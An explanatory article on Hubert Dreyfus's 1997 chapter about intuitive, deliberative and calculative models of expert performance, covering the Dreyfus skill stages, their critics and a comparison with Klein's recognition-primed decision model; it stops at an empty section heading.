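# The 1997 Dreyfus chapter on intuitive, deliberative and calculative models of expert performance

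## Who wrote the 1997 chapter, and what was it for?

"Intuitive, Deliberative, and Calculative Models of Expert Performance" is a short book chapter by Hubert L. Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. It is about how highly skilled people know what to do. Roughly, they may see at once what a situation calls for (intuition), think over what they have seen (deliberation), or work out an answer by applying rules to separate facts (calculation). Hubert wrote the chapter alone, but he developed the model of skill it discusses with his brother Stuart.

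The chapter is the second in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, a collection that Zsambok and Klein (1996) edited. The book came out in December 1996, but scholars cite it as 1997. Caroline Zsambok worked at Klein Associates, the research company of the psychologist Gary Klein. The two were helping to establish the field of naturalistic decision making (NDM), which studies how people use their experience to make decisions in real settings, such as a burning building or a cockpit. Dreyfus was a philosopher from outside the field. His chapter began as a talk that he gave at Klein's invitation, and he opened by explaining how he came to be there.

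### A dispute about pilots

By Dreyfus's account, Klein got him thinking about expertise. About twenty years earlier, Jack Thorpe, an Air Force captain and psychologist, had called Klein for advice. Thorpe disagreed with his superiors over whether pilots should prepare for emergencies by continuing to memorise rules or by training on situations. Klein told him to read *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence. The Air Force soon phoned Dreyfus and offered to sponsor research on how people acquire skills. Dreyfus knew nothing about pilots or skill acquisition, and he suggested bringing in Stuart.

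At Berkeley, Stuart Dreyfus taught operations research, the discipline that applies mathematics to planning and management. He had programmed an early computer at the Rand Corporation, taken a Harvard doctorate in applied mathematics, and written a book with Richard Bellman on dynamic programming, a technique for finding the best sequence of decisions. He specialized in formal models of decision making, but Hubert recalled that Stuart had by then at least begun to doubt them. Two years after the brothers' study of pilots, and again with Air Force money, Stuart Dreyfus wrote *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding* (1981), on the inherent limits of modelling business expertise.

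Klein and Dreyfus influenced each other. Klein recounts in *Fellow Profile* that he joined the Air Force Human Resources Laboratory in 1974, just after the Arab oil embargo had moved pilot training from aircraft to simulators. That change gave him reason to care about how expertise develops and whether an artificial environment can foster it. When Morris asked him decades later, in *Gary Klein*, who had influenced him most, Klein listed Dreyfus first and named *What Computers Can't Do* as his turning point.

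The Air Force's method was called Boldface, after the type in which flight manuals printed the critical steps. *Situational Emergency Training* (Thorpe, Martin and colleagues, 1976) describes how pilots memorised the steps, took a written quiz every week or two, and were grounded after any error until they passed. The quiz named the emergency, so pilots never practised working out what was wrong. The memorised steps also didn't suit every case. If a fire light comes on moments before touchdown in a single-seat fighter, an experienced pilot lands first and deals with the fire afterwards, because rushing through the engine-fire drill risks a bad landing.

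The squadron that trained F-15 pilots did not use Boldface. Its instructors sat with the pilot at a cockpit mock-up and described symptoms, such as a loud bang and a rising turbine temperature. The pilot had to diagnose the fault, act on it and explain the choice. Thorpe and his co-authors preferred this situational training, though they granted that memorised drills hold up well under stress and are easy to grade. They found no study of whether Boldface worked, and they had yet to carry out their own evaluation of situational training.

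### Three models of a pilot in trouble

The brothers answered in February 1979 with *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979), which compared three accounts of what happens when a pilot handles an emergency.

In the nonsituational model, the pilot follows a procedure that takes no judgement and that a computer could carry out. The pilot works from context-free features, which are facts a beginner can recognise without experience of flying, such as altitude, runway length, or whether a fire light is on. Rules sort each feature into a category, so a runway under 4,000 feet might count as short. The categories together make up a "state", and a further rule attaches a fixed sequence of movements to each state. At 200 feet, above the start of a short runway, the rule might be to pull back on the yoke and advance the throttle.

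In the situational model, an experienced pilot remembers many typical situations, which the brothers called paradigms, each blended from many particular cases. The pilot sees the present situation as similar to one of them, and seeing it that way prompts the action. Suppose a pilot is making what looks like a normal landing in a strong crosswind, then finds that the aircraft's angle into the wind can't be corrected in the space left for the approach. The situation now looks like one that calls for going around again. The brothers held that this perception of similarity is basic, meaning that the pilot does not first work out in what respect the situations are similar.

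The intermediate model lies between these two, and the brothers thought it fitted most pilots in most emergencies. In this model, the pilot recognises situations as wholes, but only coarsely, and so still has to calculate what to do. The pilot does this using maxims, which are rules of thumb whose terms make sense only to someone with experience. "High in the approach" is such a term, because a student who has flown no approaches cannot tell what counts as high. A single pilot may fit all three models, handling a familiar emergency by recognition and a strange one by rules. The brothers later divided the path from beginner to expert into five stages.

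Each model suggests a way of training pilots who already fly well under normal conditions. A nonsituational instructor defines every emergency by a list of facts. The more emergencies the list covers, the more facts the pilot must check and the longer it takes. Instructors themselves also presumably recognise emergencies by resemblance, so their lists only approximate what they respond to. The brothers expected this training to yield advanced novices at best. Intermediate training uses richly detailed examples and maxims. It should bring nearly instant recognition, but the pilot would lose time recalling the right maxim. Situational training drops the maxims and gives the pilot many more paradigms, each tied to one plan of recovery. The brothers concluded that only this training could produce highly skilled responses, and that the skill should also fade least.

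The brothers supported Thorpe's programme, but warned that a pilot who listened to the scenario as a string of facts would still be using the nonsituational model. To help pilots imagine themselves in the situation, they advised instructors to include the history of the flight and to say "You are ..." and never "The plane is ...". They also thought Boldface appropriate for beginners.

The brothers argued for their conclusion without running an experiment. They drew on Gestalt psychology, on Eleanor Rosch's finding that people classify objects by how closely they resemble a typical example, and on the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists learn good practice more from model solutions than from rules. They also pointed out that computers of the day could not recognise faces or read handwriting. Computers can now do both, although they mostly learned to do so from examples, not from rules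 that experts dictated. The brothers discounted programs that did match experts, such as the medical system MYCIN, arguing that the human experts in the comparison had access only to the same restricted data.

The most direct evidence about pilots came from a 1976 Air Force study by Joseph De Maio and colleagues, including Thorpe. Instructor pilots spotted abnormal instrument readings faster and more accurately than students did. The students appeared to scan the panel in a systematic pattern, but the researchers could detect no pattern in how the instructors scanned it. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that experts simply follow the beginner's procedure faster. It doesn't rule out a subtler procedure, and it doesn't show whether situational training turns students into such instructors. The brothers could only propose a way to test the training, which was to measure how emotionally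 involved pilots become during it and see whether involvement predicts their later performance. The case that experts don't follow rules was therefore much stronger than the case for a particular syllabus.

### From San Francisco to a movement

The brothers had already presented a version of these ideas in November 1978, at a San Francisco conference on emergency training co-chaired by Thorpe, who was by then a major. *Aircrew Emergency Decision Training* (Lucaccini, 1979) records the proceedings. The Dreyfuses were more critical of maxims there, saying they could keep a proficient pilot from mastery.

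Their natural opponents were the decision analysts. In decision analysis, a person lists the options, scores each on stated criteria or possible outcomes, and chooses the one with the highest total. Ward Edwards, who called decision analysis his own field, told the conference that every decision depends on the stakes and the odds.

Yet Edwards did not want pilots to do this in the air. He argued that properly trained fighter pilots make no tactical decisions; they recognise situations they have practised and respond as trained. This is close to the Dreyfuses' view of what good pilots do, but Edwards disagreed with them about how to prepare a pilot. He wanted analysts to work out the responses on the ground and give pilots a nearly complete set of templates, each pairing a specific set of stimuli with a planned response. That is very nearly the nonsituational model. The meeting did not settle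 the matter. Klein reported that his discussion group thought formal decision analysis did not apply to emergency training, while another group, under Martin Tolcott of the Office of Naval Research, recommended teaching pilots to estimate probabilities.

Eleven years later, in 1989, Klein and others organised the conference at which the term "naturalistic decision making" first appeared. According to Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, researchers by then knew fairly well that people did not decide by generating a set of options and comparing them all on the same dimensions. Training and decision aids that followed the formal standards had not improved decisions, and people in the field found them cumbersome. The Army had been funding alternatives since the mid-1980s. The Navy took an interest after the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and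 shot it down in 1988.

Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, published the results of the 1989 meeting. In its first chapter Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly listed eight features of real settings that laboratory tasks tend to leave out:

- problems with no clear structure
- uncertain surroundings that keep changing
- goals that shift, compete or stay vague
- actions whose results feed into the next decision
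- shortage of time
- real consequences for the person deciding
- several people with a part in the decision
- the aims and norms of an organisation

In the chapter just before Dreyfus's in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Zsambok (1997) treated these features together as one of four marks of NDM research. The other three were a focus on experienced people, on how they actually decide rather than how far they fall short of a rational standard, and on how they size up a situation as well as how they pick an option. In most laboratory research on choice, by contrast, researchers had given inexperienced subjects tasks stripped of context, concentrated on the final selection, and graded it against formal standards. Zsambok thought this approach had done practical harm. The military required commanders to develop and compare several courses of action even when time was short and one workable option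 was obvious. She did not object to laboratories as such, and counted their studies as NDM if the tasks kept enough of the complexity and subjects took them almost as seriously as real life.

The second conference, in 1994, drew about 100 researchers, according to *Decision Making in Aviation*, and the 1997 book grew out of it. Zsambok recalled that participants had spent much of the 1989 meeting defining the field by what it was not. By 1994 the field's members wanted a positive definition, and they were looking to neighbouring lines of research, above all the study of expertise. They also worried that theory was lagging because their funders mostly paid for applications. Klein conceded that NDM did not yet have central claims about how to improve decisions (quoted in Spinuzzi 2018, *Reading :: Naturalistic Decision Making*).

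Dreyfus could give the field one claim about skill that justified its preferences about method. If expert skill consists largely in seeing what kind of situation one is in, then it makes sense to study experienced people, to keep the situation intact, and to look at how they size it up before asking how they choose. Without that claim, these preferences might have looked like a list of complaints about the laboratory. This is an inference from the fit between Dreyfus's claim and the field's preferences, but the editors' placing of the chapter supports it. They put it in the opening part, "About Naturalistic Decision Making", between Zsambok's definition of the field and a chapter on related research that starts on page 29, according to Klein's list of publications. The research reports come much later, as does chapter 27, on Klein's own recognition-primed decision model, which describes experts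 who think of one workable action and check it by imagining it carried out. Dreyfus's role was to help frame the subject, and he brought no field data of his own.

Only the opening of the chapter, which includes the story of Thorpe's call, is freely available. The freely available sources for its models and argument are other Dreyfus texts. The closest in date is *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, which the brothers wrote around 1997. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) summarises the stages of learning. The main source on deliberation is the brothers' 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) pointed out its section on the subject to a critic who had overlooked it, and Rousse and Dreyfus later restated that part of the model. These texts are good evidence of what the brothers thought, but weaker evidence of how Hubert put it in 1997.

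## What are the intuitive, deliberative and calculative models?

The three models describe how a person gets from a situation to an action. The Dreyfus brothers tied them to a theory of learning, the skill model, in which a person moves through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. The stages differ in what the learner perceives and how much the learner still has to work out.

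### A driver takes an off-ramp too fast

In 2004, Stuart Dreyfus illustrated the stages with a driver who leaves the freeway too fast for the curve of the off-ramp. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021), which he wrote with the philosopher B. Scot Rousse, restates the stages and reuses the example. Both texts describe only how drivers at the three more advanced stages handle the ramp, so any account of what the two beginners would do there is extrapolated from other examples.

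A novice applies an instructor's rules to context-free features, for example, by shifting to second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. On the ramp, the novice might compare the speedometer with the posted limit and brake if the car is going faster. The novice has no perspective, meaning no sense of the kind of situation they are in, which would make some facts matter more than others. Rules like these often fail because they leave out the context, as when a driver shifts too soon on a hill and stalls the car.

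An advanced beginner has met enough real cases to recognise what the brothers called situational aspects, recurring features such as the sound of a straining engine that a teacher can point out but can't define. Maxims refer to these aspects. For example, one of Rousse and Dreyfus's maxims is to slow down and keep back when a nearby driver's head is tilted towards a phone. On the ramp, an advanced beginner has to attend to the speedometer, the speed limit, the engine and the head of the driver in front, and still has no perspective from which to rank them. Experience makes the task feel harder at first because it gives the driver more to attend to.

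The competent driver copes with the overload by choosing a perspective. She considers her speed, the road surface, the other cars and how pressed she is for time, and decides that she should slow down. She can then ignore anything irrelevant to slowing down, but she must still decide whether to ease off the accelerator, take her foot off it or brake, and exactly when. No one could list every kind of situation, so she often has no rule for choosing a perspective and feels responsible for her choice. She is relieved if she gets round the curve smoothly and shaken if she starts to skid.

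The brothers thought that learners need this emotion to progress. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described a competent driver whose dangerous overtaking nearly causes a crash. A driver who responds by revising a rule, such as resolving never to rush, stays competent but timid. One who feels the fright fully without analysing it may become a relaxed expert after enough frights and successes. Their main support for this was Patricia Benner's research on student nurses. By Stuart's account, she found that those who stayed emotionally detached stopped developing and eventually burned out.

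A proficient driver sees what matters in a situation without having to work it out. Approaching a curve on a rainy day, he feels intuitively that he is going too fast, but he still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator, and by how much. There are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it, so people learn to see what matters before they learn what to do about it. The proficient driver loses some time deciding, but less than the competent driver, who first has to decide whether she is going too fast.

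An expert driver lifts off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without deliberating. The expert has learned to distinguish several kinds of situation that a proficient driver sees as one, and each kind prompts its own response.

### Three ways of reaching an action

In the calculative model, a person chooses an action by applying rules to separate features of the situation. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the Dreyfus brothers called the reasoning of novices, advanced beginners and competent performers "calculative rationality". The proficient driver also calculates, but only to choose a response. Experts return to calculation when a situation is so new that no perspective occurs to them, or when the perspective they had breaks down. An expert American driver in England, for example, has to keep remembering which side the traffic is on. A musician used to small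 clubs may need a maxim about stepping back from the amplifier when it starts to whine. In a 1995 interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, Hubert likewise said that an unfamiliar problem "has to be solved step by step". For Rousse and Dreyfus, calculation substitutes for the intuition the expert lacks in that situation, and performance usually suffers.

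In the intuitive model, a familiar situation prompts the response directly, without the expert comparing alternatives. The expert can still come to see the situation differently. A baseball outfielder running to catch a fly ball attends to its angle of ascent and perhaps to the position of the sun. If the ball carries too far to catch, the wall and the runners on base suddenly matter, and he moves differently. Rousse and Dreyfus call this unreflective switch "reflexive reorientation". They point out that animals do it too, as when a predator stops chasing its prey and blocks the escape route.

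In the deliberative model, an expert already has an intuition and uses spare time to test it. The expert asks whether the goal that seems obvious is the right one, and whether the action that seems natural will achieve it. An expert doing this may look just like a beginner who is calculating, but the beginner is looking for a rule that will produce an answer. In the abstract of *Peripheral Vision*, a 2005 paper, the brothers wrote that experts deliberate to improve their intuition, not to replace it. The driver on the ramp has no time to deliberate, but the same driver, setting out on a freezing morning, might feel that the usual route is fine and still wonder about ice on the ramp.

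The brothers were chiefly worried about tunnel vision, in which a series of reasonable steps locks someone into the wrong view of a situation. Hubert told Shields and colleagues about an Israeli fighter pilot the brothers had interviewed. The pilot had just shot down a very good opponent and assumed the next was just as good. Nothing he tried worked, because the other man kept doing surprising things. Then he realised that he was fighting a beginner who was doing everything wrong, and shot him down at once. Hubert thought the pilot might have seen this sooner by attending to an odd detail, such as how long the other plane took to come back after each pass. He was unsure, though, whether people make such switches by reflecting, and thought they can do so only sometimes.

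### Two ways to test an intuition

By 2021 Rousse and Dreyfus preferred the term "perspectival deliberation" to the brothers' "deliberative rationality". They described two forms of it but did not claim these were the only ones.

One form of deliberation is choosing between rival perspectives. Sometimes an expert sees a situation in two ways, each suggesting a different action. The expert then imagines where each action would lead and weighs the results, allowing for confidence, risk and urgency. If there is time, the expert may ask someone more experienced. A chess player deliberates in this sense when looking several moves ahead and then judging the resulting position by feel. The Dreyfus brothers had described this in *Mind over Machine* as putting calculation at the service of intuition.

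The other form is attending to details that seem marginal. The expert has a single perspective but feels vaguely uneasy, because similar details have mattered before. Concentrating on those details may lead the expert to see the whole situation differently. For example, a chess player who studies the pieces that seem irrelevant to an attack may discover what the opponent is planning.

Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example is the Mann Gulch fire of August 1949, in Montana. A team of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, went to fight what looked like a small fire. Suddenly it was 200 yards away and closing, with flames 30 feet high. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, ordered the men to turn back towards the ridge, where there was less to burn. They had to climb through grass two and a half feet tall, and the fire kept gaining on them. Dodge told the men to drop their tools.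 He then set fire to the grass around them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned. They thought he had lost his mind. Dodge lay down in the ashes and survived. Two other men also survived, and thirteen died.

In Rousse and Dreyfus's reading, Dodge at first saw the grass only as an obstacle on the way to the ridge, though he presumably had an uneasy sense that it might matter. When he lost confidence that the crew could reach the top, he focused on the grass and saw it as something he could burn to make a refuge.

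Rousse and Dreyfus formed this interpretation after the event and introduce it with the words "We propose". They took the facts from a 1993 article by Karl Weick, who had drawn on Norman Maclean's 1992 book about the fire. Dodge's earlier unease is their supposition. Their own categories allow other readings. If Dodge, without reflection, saw the grass as something to burn, he switched perspective as the outfielder did. If he gave up on the ridge and reasoned from what he knew about fire, he was calculating. The reported facts fit all of these readings, so the case is better as an illustration of perspectival deliberation than as evidence that Dodge engaged in it.

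### Are there really five stages?

The brothers first set out a five-stage sequence in a report for the Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980). They analysed how people described their changing perception of a task as they learned it, using David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's work on chess players, pilot interviews and flight manuals. They did not run an experiment of their own.

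They defended this choice by arguing that laboratories distort skilled behaviour. In one study they cited, judges who knew they were taking part in an experiment set bail according to the published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on what attorneys and probation officers recommended. The brothers also cited an experiment in which 24 people had to check whether a rule held. Twenty-two chose correctly when the rule was about sealed envelopes and stamps, but only seven did when it was about arbitrary symbols. These results suggest that familiar, concrete settings change how people think, but they don't show that people learn in stages.

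The stages have also changed. In 1980 they were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. The brothers derived them from four mental functions, each of which changes from a primitive to a sophisticated form in a fixed order, giving five stages. The learner first comes to remember situational aspects as well as features, then to recognise whole situations, then to decide intuitively, and finally to become absorbed in the task instead of monitoring it. The "competent" performer of 1980, who recognises aspects but can't rank them, is roughly the advanced beginner of the later version. Choosing a perspective later became a stage of its own. Absorption became a passing state, and by 2021 "mastery" was a sixth stage for experts who look for new perspectives. Rousse and Dreyfus's example is the high jumper Dick Fosbury, who saw that foam landing mats allowed him to go over the bar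 backwards. These are sensible refinements of a description, but the texts report no measurements that made them necessary.

Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), objected that the evidence for stages is poor. Psychologists find it hard to establish that any development happens in distinct stages, and people can be expert in one part of a field and less fluent in another. The Dreyfuses accepted that a person's level varies from problem to problem. Gobet and Chassy replied that this made the stages only suggestive, which undermines one of the theory's main contributions. They also disputed the Dreyfuses' claim that learners move from abstract rules to concrete cases. In physics, experts solve problems at a deep, abstract level, while novices stay with concrete, superficial features.

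The unevenness is less damaging than Gobet and Chassy suggest. The stages could describe how a person handles a given kind of situation, so someone could be an expert on dry roads and merely competent on ice. But that makes it harder to say what would count against the stages. They would require a break in the learning of a single task, and the best hint of one is a story Hubert told Shields and colleagues. Researchers filmed beginners, competent people and experts giving CPR, then asked viewers at each level to pick out the experts. Beginners couldn't, competent viewers chose the competent performers, who were following the rules they knew, and only experts recognised the experts. This suggests a real difference between competence and expertise, though Hubert gave no figures, and it wouldn't establish the boundaries between the other stages.

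Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses the stages without testing them. *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, a 2025 review, found that the Dreyfus model was the most cited theoretical framework, although the model gives no concrete guidance on how closely to supervise trainees at each stage. *Clinical Nurse Specialists' Journey From Novice to Expert*, a 2026 review, uses Benner's nursing version as its framework. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) describes a program that teaches people to land a simulated drone and, after each attempt, assigns them to one of four stages adapted from the Dreyfus model. The designers defined these stages in advance, so assigning learners to them can't show whether skill develops in steps.

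A more direct approach is to look for sudden changes during learning. *Beyond Performance Scores* (2025) did this with trainees practising a motor skill over several days. A transition appeared on the sixth day in measurements of brain connectivity and on the fifth in performance scores. But the study used Fitts and Posner's three-phase model, and its trainees never reached the final, automatic phase. No one appears to have done the same for the Dreyfus stages.

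### What counts as normal?

The best-known sentence in *Mind over Machine* begins, "When things are proceeding normally, experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions". Instead, they rely on responses that have usually worked before. The opening condition limits the claim to situations familiar enough to prompt a response. Without it, the sentence would be false, since experts do sometimes stop and think, and can calculate when something is new.

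In *The Future of Expertise*, the psychologist Fernand Gobet (2018) nevertheless read the Dreyfus brothers as saying that experts neither think analytically nor search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. He said they had ignored De Groot, who asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move and found that experts search a good deal when they need to.

Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) “The Future of Expertise”* (2018), pointing to the condition and to the book's section on deliberative rationality. They added that Stuart had discussed De Groot in 1982, quoting his remark that a master immediately knows in which direction to search. Stuart argued then that chess is a special case because a chess position is complete and objective, so a player can grasp an imagined future position as well as the present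 one, which decision-makers in other fields may not be able to do. He also argued that looking ahead can't be crucial even in chess, because strong masters still play at expert level with only ten seconds a move.

In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) considered normal and abnormal situations separately. Of the three positions he discussed from De Groot's study, two might count as unusual, but position A was normal. Several players remarked that it resembled positions or openings they knew, but they still searched. For abnormal situations, Gobet said the Dreyfus brothers contradicted themselves, because *Mind over Machine* says both that experts calculate and that they don't, without saying when.

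Dreyfus and Rousse were right that the model had never ruled out search. But Gobet's reading had some basis, because the book also says that experts "act arationally" and that the quality of a chess move depends surprisingly little on anything beyond intuition. The later account of deliberation largely removes the contradiction. In that account, experts deliberate when they have a perspective to examine, and calculate when no perspective occurs to them or the current one fails.

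Stuart overstated the point about ten seconds a move. Gobet and Chassy cite a study in which results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, shared 81% of their variance with ordinary ratings. So mostly the same players do best in fast and ordinary games, which fits the idea that much of their skill is intuitive. This doesn't show that they play as well in fast games, and other studies found that players get worse with less time, although grandmasters remain fairly strong. Ten seconds is also enough time for a little searching.

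Stuart had tried to close that gap with an experiment. The international master Julio Kaplan added up numbers, read out at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. Gobet and Chassy replied that the brothers hadn't reported how far apart the two players were, or how Kaplan played without the distraction. In larger controlled experiments, a second task that tied up players' attention made their moves substantially worse. Gobet and Chassy agreed that intuition is important in expert chess, but objected that the brothers neglected the analysis that goes with it.

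On the remaining position, A, a defender could say that De Groot's players had time to think and were told to do so, and that the model allows experts to deliberate in familiar situations. *Mind over Machine* does say that experts deliberate when time permits and the outcome is crucial. But serious chess players have about three minutes a move on average and care about the result, so thinking ahead is part of an ordinary game. "Normally" therefore can't just mean "in the usual course of the work".

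A defender could instead say that position A wasn't familiar enough, though it's unclear how anyone would know. Rousse and Dreyfus say that experts fall back on calculation in "sufficiently novel" situations, but their only measure of novelty is whether a perspective occurs to the expert. If a situation counts as normal whenever the expert acts at once, and as novel whenever the expert stops to calculate, no observation could contradict the claim.

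Researchers could measure familiarity in advance, for example by counting how often a player has met a type of position or a driver has taken a particular ramp. The model would then have to predict when experts stop to think, given the time available and what is at stake. Until someone does this, the claim is most convincing for skills like driving, where there is little time to think and most situations are routine. In chess, the evidence supports a more modest claim, that intuition directs an expert's search and that experts rely on it heavily when time is short.

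## How does the Dreyfus account relate to Klein's recognition-primed decision model?

Gary Klein interviewed experts, beginning with fire commanders, and reached a view of expertise much like the Dreyfus brothers'. From the commanders' answers, he and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, which describes how experienced people can act well without comparing options. The Dreyfus skill model mainly describes how beginners become experts, which the RPD model doesn't cover.

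### How the RPD model works

In his chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, the 1993 collection by Klein and colleagues, Klein explained the model with a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke from the front, then found flames climbing the laundry chute from the basement. He recognised a vertical shaft fire that was just getting under way. According to Klein, a person who recognises a situation as typical grasps four things about it:

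- which cues matter (here, how far the fire had climbed)
- which goals are realistic (putting the fire out before it spread)
- what to expect (that crews could get above the fire in time)
- what people typically do about it (send hoses to the first and second floors)

The expectation was wrong. The crews found that the fire had already passed the second floor, and the commander saw smoke under the eaves when he returned to the front. He pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke down the hall. He now saw that he could no longer contain the fire without endangering the residents, so he switched to search and rescue and called a second alarm. The front stairway, which had hardly mattered before, became the main way out.

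If there is time, the commander checks the typical action by imagining it carried out. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who arrived at a car crash where the driver was unconscious inside and none of the doors worked. Standard procedure was to cut the car open with a hydraulic tool. The officer noticed the roof supports had snapped and realised his crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the angle of the lift, how to support the driver's back and how to turn him. He ran through it at least twice, found no problem, and gave the order.

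If the imagined action runs into trouble, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next one. Another officer had to secure a semi-conscious woman lying face down on the supports of a highway sign. He rejected the standard harness because it fastens from the front and turning her over would have been dangerous. He rejected the next standard device for the same reason, and couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. He considered four options in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

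The rescue nearly failed. The belt was too big for the woman, and she slipped out of it and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Someone who stops at the first option that seems workable can miss a better one.

Klein added a step for uncertain cases in his own chapter of the 1997 book. Zsambok explained in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that people use this diagnostic step when they doubt their reading of a situation or have several explanations for it. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, a report for the Army, Klein (1997) described the step as building a story that accounts for the available information. If there are rival explanations, people may build a story for each and judge which is the most consistent and plausible, even when they don't compare possible actions. Klein's team had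 seen people build such stories in new studies, and other researchers had found that jurors do it with evidence.

### What the fire commanders reported

For the original study, the researchers interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The interviews lasted about two hours and covered 32 challenging or unusual incidents. The researchers drew up a timeline for each incident and identified 156 decision points in total, when the officer could have acted differently. They estimated that the officers made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute.

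The researchers had expected commanders to compare just two options at a time. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it proved too conservative. The table shows how the officers handled the decision points and separates out a fire at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain.

| What the officer did | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation as typical | 10 | 114 |
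| Remembered a particular earlier incident | 0 | 3 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Overall, officers compared options at 18 (12%) of the decision points. Even then, they usually judged by one or two considerations, such as speed or safety, and no one scored every option on every criterion.

The pumping-station fire fits the Dreyfus brothers' view that experts fall back on calculation when a situation is too new. The local chiefs had never faced anything like it. They argued about what to do, took the third day off to plan, and finally brought in consultants who saw at once what was needed. The evidence that the situation was unfamiliar comes from the chiefs' careers, not just from their stopping to think, which avoids the circularity that threatened the brothers' claim about chess. But the chiefs also had more time than usual and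 mostly decided in groups, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain why they deliberated.

*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, a 2025 article from Klein's training company, ShadowBox Training, gives the result as 117 out of 134, which leaves out the pumping station fire. The article also attributes most of the exceptions to that fire, but the fire accounts for only 12 of the 29 in the 1988 count.

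The officers described their thinking from memory, and about a third of the incidents were more than three years old. They rarely saw themselves as choosing, so the interviewers often had to ask what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. The researchers didn't formally check whether different coders would classify the answers the same way. However, to avoid leading the officers towards recognition, they asked first about rules and comparisons, and the officers insisted that they hadn't considered the alternatives.

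Officers might still have compared options without being aware of it. Klein replied in 1993 that anyone who believes this has to prove it. That is a fair answer to an unsupported suspicion, but people can't directly observe themselves matching patterns either. In 1988 Klein and colleagues were more cautious, writing that "we do not present our data as firm evidence supporting our model" and offering the interviews as a source of hypotheses.

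Later studies produced lower figures, partly because the original study had included trivial decisions. In Klein's 1993 summary, experienced fire commanders used recognition for 58% of their non-routine command decisions and less experienced ones for 46%, but this gap rests on only 81 decisions and could be chance. Design engineers, who weren't short of time, used recognition for 60% of difficult decisions, so people don't rely on it only when rushed.

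### Are an expert's first ideas good?

Experts can do without comparing options only if the first option they think of is reasonably good. Klein, Wolf and colleagues tested this in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995). They asked 16 skilled players to think aloud about four difficult positions and noted the first move each player mentioned.

Klein's 1997 report compares these first moves with grandmasters' assessments of the same positions. The grandmasters had awarded points to only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%), but 41 of the 64 first moves earned points (64%). This is better evidence than the interviews because it doesn't depend on memory and uses an outside standard of quality. But beating random choice is a weak test, since even weak players avoid absurd moves. And 23 of the first moves earned no points, which is a good reason to check a first idea.

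More recently, Raab and colleagues found that chess players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones. But players were especially vulnerable in tactical positions under time pressure.

### How close are the two accounts?

The Dreyfus and Klein accounts of familiar situations are very similar. The prototypes described by Klein's team are much the same as the "paradigms" in the Dreyfus brothers' 1979 report. The team had expected fire officers to reason from particular past fires, but found that officers who had attended hundreds of house fires had mostly merged them into a general sense of what such fires are like.

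Klein's team also looked for rules that a complete novice could safely follow, and found none. A rule such as "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" doesn't help someone who can't tell when a roof is about to collapse. The team called such rules "context-free", which is the Dreyfus brothers' term, although the team's report doesn't cite them.

"Calculation" means different things in the two accounts. Klein contrasts recognition with comparing options, while the Dreyfus brothers contrast it with following rules. A beginner who follows rules may also consider only one option. Klein's 1993 summary includes tank platoon cadets in their first ten days of training, who can hardly have been experts but made 42% of their decisions without comparing options. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that people decide without comparing options than that they decide without following rules.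 Klein's team acknowledged that a rule becomes hard to distinguish from a prototype once it takes account of context.

"Deliberation" also has two meanings. Klein's team counted an officer as deliberating if he compared options, whereas the Dreyfus brothers' expert deliberates by testing an intuition. The officer at the car crash tested his intuition by imagining a run-through, so he used deliberative rationality even though he compared no options.

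The match isn't complete, because the run-through tests an action, while the brothers worried more about a mistaken view of the whole situation. Klein's diagnostic step is closer to that concern, since weighing two explanations of what is happening resembles choosing between rival perspectives, as Rousse and Dreyfus described it. The highway rescue is harder to classify. After the standard devices failed, the officer was working out how each piece of equipment fastened, which the brothers might have called calculation.

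Whether acting on recognition counts as deciding depends on the definition of a decision. According to ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions." The chief said he followed protocol, then admitted it wasn't written down. Klein counted such actions as decisions because there were reasonable alternatives, which someone with less experience might have chosen. The Dreyfus brothers judged by what the expert does and experiences, and so denied that experts normally make decisions.

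This disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides think the expert sees one thing to do and does it. Klein's definition is useful for research and training because it picks out the moments when experience makes a difference. But it can give the impression that the expert was aware of making a choice.

### Stuart Dreyfus's System 0

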